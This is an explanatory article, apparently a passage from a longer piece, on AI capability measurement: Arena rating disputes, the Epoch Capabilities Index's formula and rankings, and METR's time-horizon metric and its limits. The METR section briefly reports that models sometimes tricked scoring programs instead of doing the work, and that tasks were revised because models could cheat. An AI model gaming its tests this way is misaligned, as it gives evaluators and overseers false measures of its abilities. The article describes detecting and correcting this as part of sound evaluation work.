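The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulations were flawed. They said any developer could submit models for private testing, and it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They also said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't simply report its highest score from testing.

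This answers part of the complaint. If the published rating comes to depend mainly on votes cast after release, those votes will gradually remove the 20 points due to luck. But the 27 versions may also differ in ways that voters like, such as a friendlier tone or longer answers, and the company can pick the version voters like most. New votes would not remove that advantage, because the new voters are likely to have similar tastes to the earlier ones.

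## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests combined into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single number and puts the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind paid for the paper, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

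### Joining tests that overlap

Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third model that shares a test with each. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B 88% on an easy test, while B scores 12% and model C 50% on a hard one. In logits, B is 2 above A on the easy test, and C is 2 above B on the hard test. If a logit represents the same difference in capability on both tests, C is 4 above A. C should then score about 98% on the easy test and A about 2% on the hard one.

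But a logit may not represent the same difference in ability on both tests. If the hard test's questions are all about equally difficult, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, and C may be only slightly better than B. Checking this takes at least two shared models. The gap between their scores on the easy test shows how far apart they are in ability, and the gap on the hard test shows how much its scores change with that difference. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

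Here are five models from an early version of the index, with some of the scores Epoch AI used. The OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice papers for the AIME contest.

| Model | ECI at the time | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o1-mini (high) | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
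| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta, has no test in common with GPT-5 here. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini connect GSM8K to the mock AIME, and o1-mini connects the mock AIME to FrontierMath. Some links are weak. GPT-4's 1% on the mock AIME, for instance, is consistent with a wide range of abilities. The index uses many links across dozens of benchmarks, so no single link matters much.

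### The formula

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, the number the index reports. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The function σ reverses the logit, turning any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

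The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Truong and colleagues used a version of it without slopes to find faulty questions in benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which tests whether models can do machine learning on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, so its expected score on WeirdML is

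σ(0.08 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.368) ≈ 59%

The same calculation gives 72% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, 253 free numbers in all, to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A mild penalty discouraged extreme values. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.86), and the typical error was about 10 percentage points.

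Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because many benchmarks don't publish question-level results. With this method, splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. The current index includes FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 and its Tier 4 as separate benchmarks, so FrontierMath probably counts for more than it would as a single benchmark.

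### Why the scale needs two fixed points

The formula depends only on the product of the slope and the gap between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also gives the same predicted scores. The data therefore cannot determine where the scale's zero is or how large its unit is.

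Ho and colleagues settled both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the second fixed point at launch was GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. The 20 points between the two models are therefore set by definition. As with Arena ratings, percentages of an ECI score are meaningless, so a model at 165 is not "10% better" than GPT-5.

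In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65, so one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

### How fast the frontier rises

From 2023 to late 2025, frontier capability rose by 0.55 of the paper's units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5-high. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, nearly all the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

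Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42. The pace also changed within the period being averaged. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024.

The fit uses no release dates, so the method doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time. But the shape of the trend depends on the formula. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fit the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.87. This supports Lewis's objection about spacing. A 10-point gain on the ECI scale is supposed to be equally impressive at 100 and at 140, but the benchmark data cannot confirm that.

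Users' impressions don't show whether the index spaces models correctly either. In the version with older data, a GPT-3 model scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had already got used to intermediate models such as GPT-4o and o3. They also warn that the GPT-3 estimate is unreliable because it comes from few scores.

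### Converting capability into hours of work

To give the scale a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The relationship they found is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is in the paper's units, not ECI points. The results must be in minutes, because the formula gives 3.8 for GPT-4 and Nguyen and Fithian put that model's time horizon at four minutes.

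| Model | C | 3.69 × C − 4.58 | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 3.8 minutes |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 5.20 | 181 minutes, or about 3 hours |

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to about 60% of the models in METR's data and kept the rest to test it. The R² was 0.85. Predicting time horizons from GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

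By this formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI gives a similar figure of roughly 5 points at the time of the index's launch. With capability rising 0.55 units a year, the time horizon would grow 7.6-fold a year and double about every four months. (The paper's main text says about five months, but its own footnote works out to four.)

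Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks. The formula gives that result for a capability of 4.5 if a week means 168 hours. But time horizons measure working time, and in 40-hour weeks the forecast would be about 70 weeks. Either way, the forecast extrapolates far beyond the three hours the formula gives for GPT-5-high.

Because of this relationship, a straight line on the ECI chart corresponds to exponential growth on the time-horizon chart. Lewis calls the two charts "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis" and argues that neither measures capability itself. A commenter on Epoch AI's post introducing the index prefers the ECI as a measure of general capability because it draws on more data from a wider range of tasks. A model's time horizon can rise because the model becomes more reliable at long coding tasks, whereas a higher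 ECI requires it to improve on several benchmarks that are hard for other models.

The index now includes METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks, so some agreement between the two measures is built in. This doesn't affect the R² of 0.85, because the paper's 38 benchmarks did not include the time horizons.

### How the index has changed

An early version of the index covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' reported scores for the other 14.

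Many of the newer benchmarks involve long tasks, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, rather than exam questions. The "general capability" that the index measures therefore changes somewhat as the list of benchmarks changes, and a model's ECI can change without the model being retested. Anthropic has its own version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

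Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for known faults. If guessing earns a score of g and a perfect solver would earn u, then in effect a score s becomes

(s − g)/(u − g)

Epoch AI found faults in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, so the highest score a model can be expected to reach (u) is 57%. The score expected from guessing (g) is about zero. GPT-5's raw score of 25% therefore counts as 44% (25 ÷ 57).

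Epoch AI used to give each of a model's reasoning settings its own ECI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 142.5 with extended reasoning and 138.1 without it. Epoch AI now combines a model's settings, using the highest score on each benchmark. This better reflects what a model can do at its best, but it may mix results from settings that a user can't choose at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECI was 146.9 by September 2026, although the benchmarks had also changed.

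Developers may train their models for well-known benchmarks, which would raise the index without a matching gain in general ability. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that major companies had cited in their announcements with benchmarks that none had cited. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the cited benchmarks, or two to three months of progress. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

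In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI introduced a Bayesian version of the index. The older method found the single set of values that fit best, then estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of the scores. The new method produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's ECI is the average of its range, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

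The new method also treats errors differently. Suppose σ_b is the typical error on a benchmark when the expected score is 50%. For any expected score μ, the typical error is then

2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the typical error shrinks to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95% and to 2 points at 99%. Scoring 94% when 99% was expected is therefore more surprising than scoring 45% when 50% was expected, though the older method treated the two misses as equal. The new method also estimates σ_b separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence.

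### The leading models

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, before those models came out and the method changed.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
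| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of each other, and each one's interval is about 6 points wide, so their order is uncertain. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that gap is four to five months of progress.

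The two fixed models have no intervals because their scores are set by definition. Intervals generally get wider further from those scores. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Llama 2-7B, at 98.4, has one 16 points wide. Part of this uncertainty is about how far the whole scale stretches above GPT-5, and changing that stretch would move all the leading models up or down together. The gap between two leading models may therefore be less uncertain than it would seem from their separate intervals. The Bayesian method can estimate such gaps directly, which was one of Epoch AI's reasons for adopting it.

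If 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the top of Claude Fable 5's interval corresponds to a time horizon about 2.4 times as long as the bottom, so an ECI score is a rough guide to how long a task a model can complete.

### Is one number enough?

The formula assumes that a more capable model does better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing actual scores with predicted scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognize the country in an image, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

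Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern using principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many measured scores with a few underlying ones. Two underlying scores explained most of the variation between models. One was close to what the ECI measures. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it was high for models that were strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were.

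Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general one. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other tests.

Comparing AI with people is harder on a single scale. Most people score nearly 100% on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. One number can't show that people are ahead of these models on the puzzles and behind them on the science.

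In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a version of the index that measures four skills. Each benchmark has its own weight for each skill, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of specialists.

| Skill | Some of the tests that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
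| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and a visual physics test | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA and FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Apparently below people, but no recent leading model took these tests |

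Even the 2023 models score higher than every group of people on the science skill, probably because the tests reward factual knowledge of a whole field, which few people have.

The version with four skills predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a version with one. However, the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker, and at first their repeated runs produced different sets of skills. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four runs out of ten ranked people differently on agentic tasks. The data show fairly clearly that there is more than one skill, but not exactly what the skills are.

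The single number still predicts most scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues chose one dimension because it was the simplest version of an untested method, and they invited others to add more dimensions.

Part of this success comes from the wide range of ability among the models. Claude Fable 5 is so far ahead of Llama 2-7B that any reasonable average would rank them correctly. Ranking the top models is harder. Near the middle of each test's range, a gap of one ECI point changes the expected score by about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI, which is less than the formula's typical error of 10 points. The index is well suited to tracking progress over years, but coding tests are a better guide for choosing between two leading models for coding.

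### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

The paper's chart shows the hardest benchmarks well above the best models of late 2025, but Ho and colleagues think these difficulties are somewhat overestimated, because nearly all the scores on the newest tests are at the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. The gap may therefore be smaller than the chart suggests.

Suppose GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150, gets 1% on a new test. The logit of 1% is −4.6. If the test has the same slope as ARC-AGI, its difficulty is 150 + 4.6/0.21, which is about 172. If it has the same slope as WeirdML, its difficulty is 207. Until some models do well on the test, there is little evidence about which slope is right.

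When models score about 1% on a test, a difficulty estimate that is far too low fits their scores much worse than one that is far too high. The low estimate makes the formula predict scores of 10% or 20%, while the high one makes it predict 0%, which is nearly right. This is probably why the errors tend to be overestimates.

Faulty questions also make a test look harder than it is. Epoch AI corrects for known faults, but people often discover faults long after a benchmark's release. This happened with FrontierMath, whose Tier 4 was among the hardest tests in the paper.

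## METR's time horizon: progress measured in hours of human work

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most people have a fair idea of what an hour's work is, so the measure is easier to grasp than an ECI of 150, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. By November 2026 the time horizon of the best models had risen to about a working week, from four minutes for GPT-4.

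### Timing people and running models

METR's tasks come from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. It has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar ones, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). RE-Bench has AI research tasks with an eight-hour limit, and SWAA has tasks that take people a minute or less. A task might be to look up a fact, write a function or train a program to sort data into categories. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is a success.

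To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They average about five years of experience, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results. Typically about four people attempt a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

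When a task has no reliable human completion time, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied are timed this way.

To test a model, METR connects it to a program that lets it run commands and use tools, and adjusts this setup using a small, separate set of tasks. METR then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR rescores them where necessary. Evaluating one model takes at least one to two weeks.

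### From successes to a number of minutes

METR next fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to a task's human time in minutes, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logit. Each time the task length doubles, the logit falls by β. At a 50% success rate the logit is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At an 80% success rate the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

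Suppose a model attempts five tasks, six times each. The invented results below give α = 5.82 and β = 0.97.

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 5 | 87% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 1 | 13% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0 | 2% |

The 50% time horizon is 2^6 = 64 minutes and the 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes. The gap can be wider for real models. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR's report on the model.

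Now suppose the model also succeeds in two of its six runs on the 17-hour task. Refitting the curve raises the 50% time horizon from 64 to 109 minutes but lowers the 80% time horizon from 24 to 17 minutes, even though the model did no worse on any task. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it has to become flatter to fit the new successes, and this lowers the fitted chance of success on short tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, warned of this effect in a January 2026 note for METR and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

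The real calculation also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen puzzles from one family count as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR draws random collections of families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve to each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### What the number does not mean

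The two hours in a two-hour time horizon measure how hard a task is, in human working time, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write and test it in stages.

An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every run, six runs on a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with the roughly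 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted chances were right. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than one would expect from the 50% figure, because the model often lacks something that the task requires.

METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

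An employer also can't tell from a model's time horizon which jobs to hand over to it. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a 99% time horizon, which would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faults in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero.

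### Three versions of the chart

METR published the first version in March 2025, with 170 tasks. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because people had found the instructions confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

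With the newer suite, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% confidence interval: 107 to 161). METR describes this as 20% faster progress, though it amounts to 26% more doublings a year. The trend steepened because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose.

| Model | Released | Version 1.0 (95% interval) | Version 1.1 (95% interval) |
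| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

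GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, between two versions of METR's tests, although the model had not changed. METR also moved to new software for running the tests, but that accounts for a relatively small share of the differences. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions are not independent measurements, since they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.

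Both versions give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR couldn't easily rerun.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval of six to nearly 98 hours, according to the AI news site Aigazine. Within weeks, on March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the figure as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66, and cautioned against taking the specific number literally. The other figures in the table date from January, before the correction.

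In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete (Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite". METR had published no time horizon for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so a gap in the chart that spring did not mean progress had paused.

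The third version came out on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks, as well as some that call for judgment and are not scored automatically. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures fit the earlier ones fairly well, since at that pace it takes a little over six months to go from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week, which would be reached in August 2026.

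METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives it as four. Four months is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023. The doubling time depends on the period it covers. In Time Horizon 1.1 it is 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

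### Too few long tasks

For most of 2025 the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Success on one or two more of them could noticeably change a model's position on the chart. Kwa accepts that the estimates for individual models are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was so wide that Kwa couldn't tell whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

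By February 2026 the shortage was worse. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated times of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably. It never solved the other five, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the point where success drops to 50%. If a random redraw of the data omits most of those five, the fitted time horizon rises sharply. The model's interval extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours.

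METR's main reply is that the chart was built to measure the slope of the trend, which can stay about the same even if single points are far off. The figures in the table allow a rough check. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of about 206. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. Using the top of GPT-4's interval and the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's gives a doubling time of 6.3 months, and the opposite extremes give 3.1 months. The doubling time is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, while Claude Opus 4.6's own time horizon is uncertain by a factor of 12.

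More tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive because someone has to write and check them and pay professionals to spend days on them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less and that METR had to build much longer ones, and this work led to the November update.

### Estimated human times

METR avoided part of that expense by estimating how long most of the long tasks would take people. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured times for only five of them, one fewer than in the original version. Faisal reports that human times in the November suite are mostly estimates.

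An error in the human times doesn't necessarily affect the doubling time. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would be twice as long too, and the line on the chart would move up without changing its slope. Random errors on single tasks largely cancel out, and Kwa reports that adding such errors to the data made little difference. The suite's tasks also differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold error at one end is fairly small by comparison.

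The doubling time does change if the errors grow with the length of the task. If the estimates are right for short tasks but tasks rated at 12 hours really take six, the rise since GPT-4 would be 6.7 doublings instead of 7.7, or one every 5.2 months instead of 4.6. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this possibility, and Kwa agrees that it could have distorted the apparent speedup in 2025. Such errors matter more for the November chart, because the estimates for the newest models depend on the longest tasks, and people have attempted few of those.

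In the most detailed outside check, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating each human time as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves were much less stable. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

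That analysis also counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. An attempt abandoned after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and including failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so the true correction is probably smaller.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this possible bias and asked METR for the data to do so.

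### People new to the project

METR measures how long tasks take people who have never seen the code or data before. Most professional work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing a project well. An engineer who has maintained a program for years may need 20 minutes for a repair that takes a contractor two hours, so the chart overstates what AI can do compared with that engineer.

METR acknowledges that its human times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in an ordinary job. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. METR had good reason to time people new to the project, since the AI doesn't know the project either and METR wanted tasks that were fair to both. This choice also makes the chart more relevant to work a company could send to an outside contractor than to the work of its senior staff.

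Kwa notes that the top engineers at AI companies would also be faster than METR's contractors. This bias and the one from ignoring failed attempts work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how nearly they cancel. These biases alone could easily make the absolute values on the chart wrong by a factor of two.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fields in which AI is unusually strong. In July 2025 METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, using existing benchmarks. Time horizons grew roughly exponentially in those fields too. In mathematics they were about as long as in software, but for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on it. A model with a two-hour time horizon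 on software would have a time horizon of one to three minutes on such tasks.

Physical work can be even further behind. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with roughly two hours for software tasks in the original suite. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so no single figure can describe what a model can do across all of it.

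The method hardly works in some fields. It assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but METR found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos. OpenAI had a similar result with SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price, which should be a decent guide to the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa does not know why. Since SWE-Lancer also consists of software work, the relationship in METR's suite may depend partly on how METR chose its tasks.

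Mathematics is a more favorable case. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The study compared METR's logistic curve with one in which a model's chance of success falls exponentially as the time people need for a problem increases. Both curves gave similar time horizons and much the same ranking of models. The study nonetheless treats the time horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the problems and on the people chosen for comparison.

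### Training on similar work

AI companies train their models on tasks that a computer can grade, because the grade provides an automatic signal of what to reinforce. METR also uses tasks of this kind, because it scores them with programs. A company can gain an advantage on METR's tasks without copying any of them, just by training on many programming and cybersecurity exercises, which it has commercial reasons to do anyway. The time horizon could then rise faster than models' ability to do work that a computer can't grade.

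Kwa largely concedes this. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard for a small nonprofit. Like other benchmark builders, METR also favors tasks that models may solve soon. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but Kwa accepts that favoring such tasks could bias the results.

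The original study found some evidence of the problem, since models did worse on "messier" tasks, which looked more like ordinary work. The problem weakens claims about jobs more than comparisons between models. A model with a 12-hour time horizon is almost certainly better at programming than one with a one-hour horizon, but it may still be unable to do 12 hours of a programmer's actual work.

### Where ten times longer is not ten times harder

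METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are really equal steps, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t):

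ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. It can rise or stay flat but never fall, so longer tasks cannot become easier on average. All 26 systems share the same f and β, while α measures each system's ability.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumed, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon from about 3 minutes to about 25. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger gain, even though that is also roughly a tenfold increase.

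In a second, more elaborate version, each task can be harder or easier than the average for its length, and tasks in the same family tend to differ from that average in the same direction. Because repeated runs usually agree, this version also doesn't count six identical results as six separate pieces of evidence.

To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian hid a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them from the rest. Both new versions did better than a slightly improved form of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly models of GPT-4's generation. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding mostly changes the middle of the chart.

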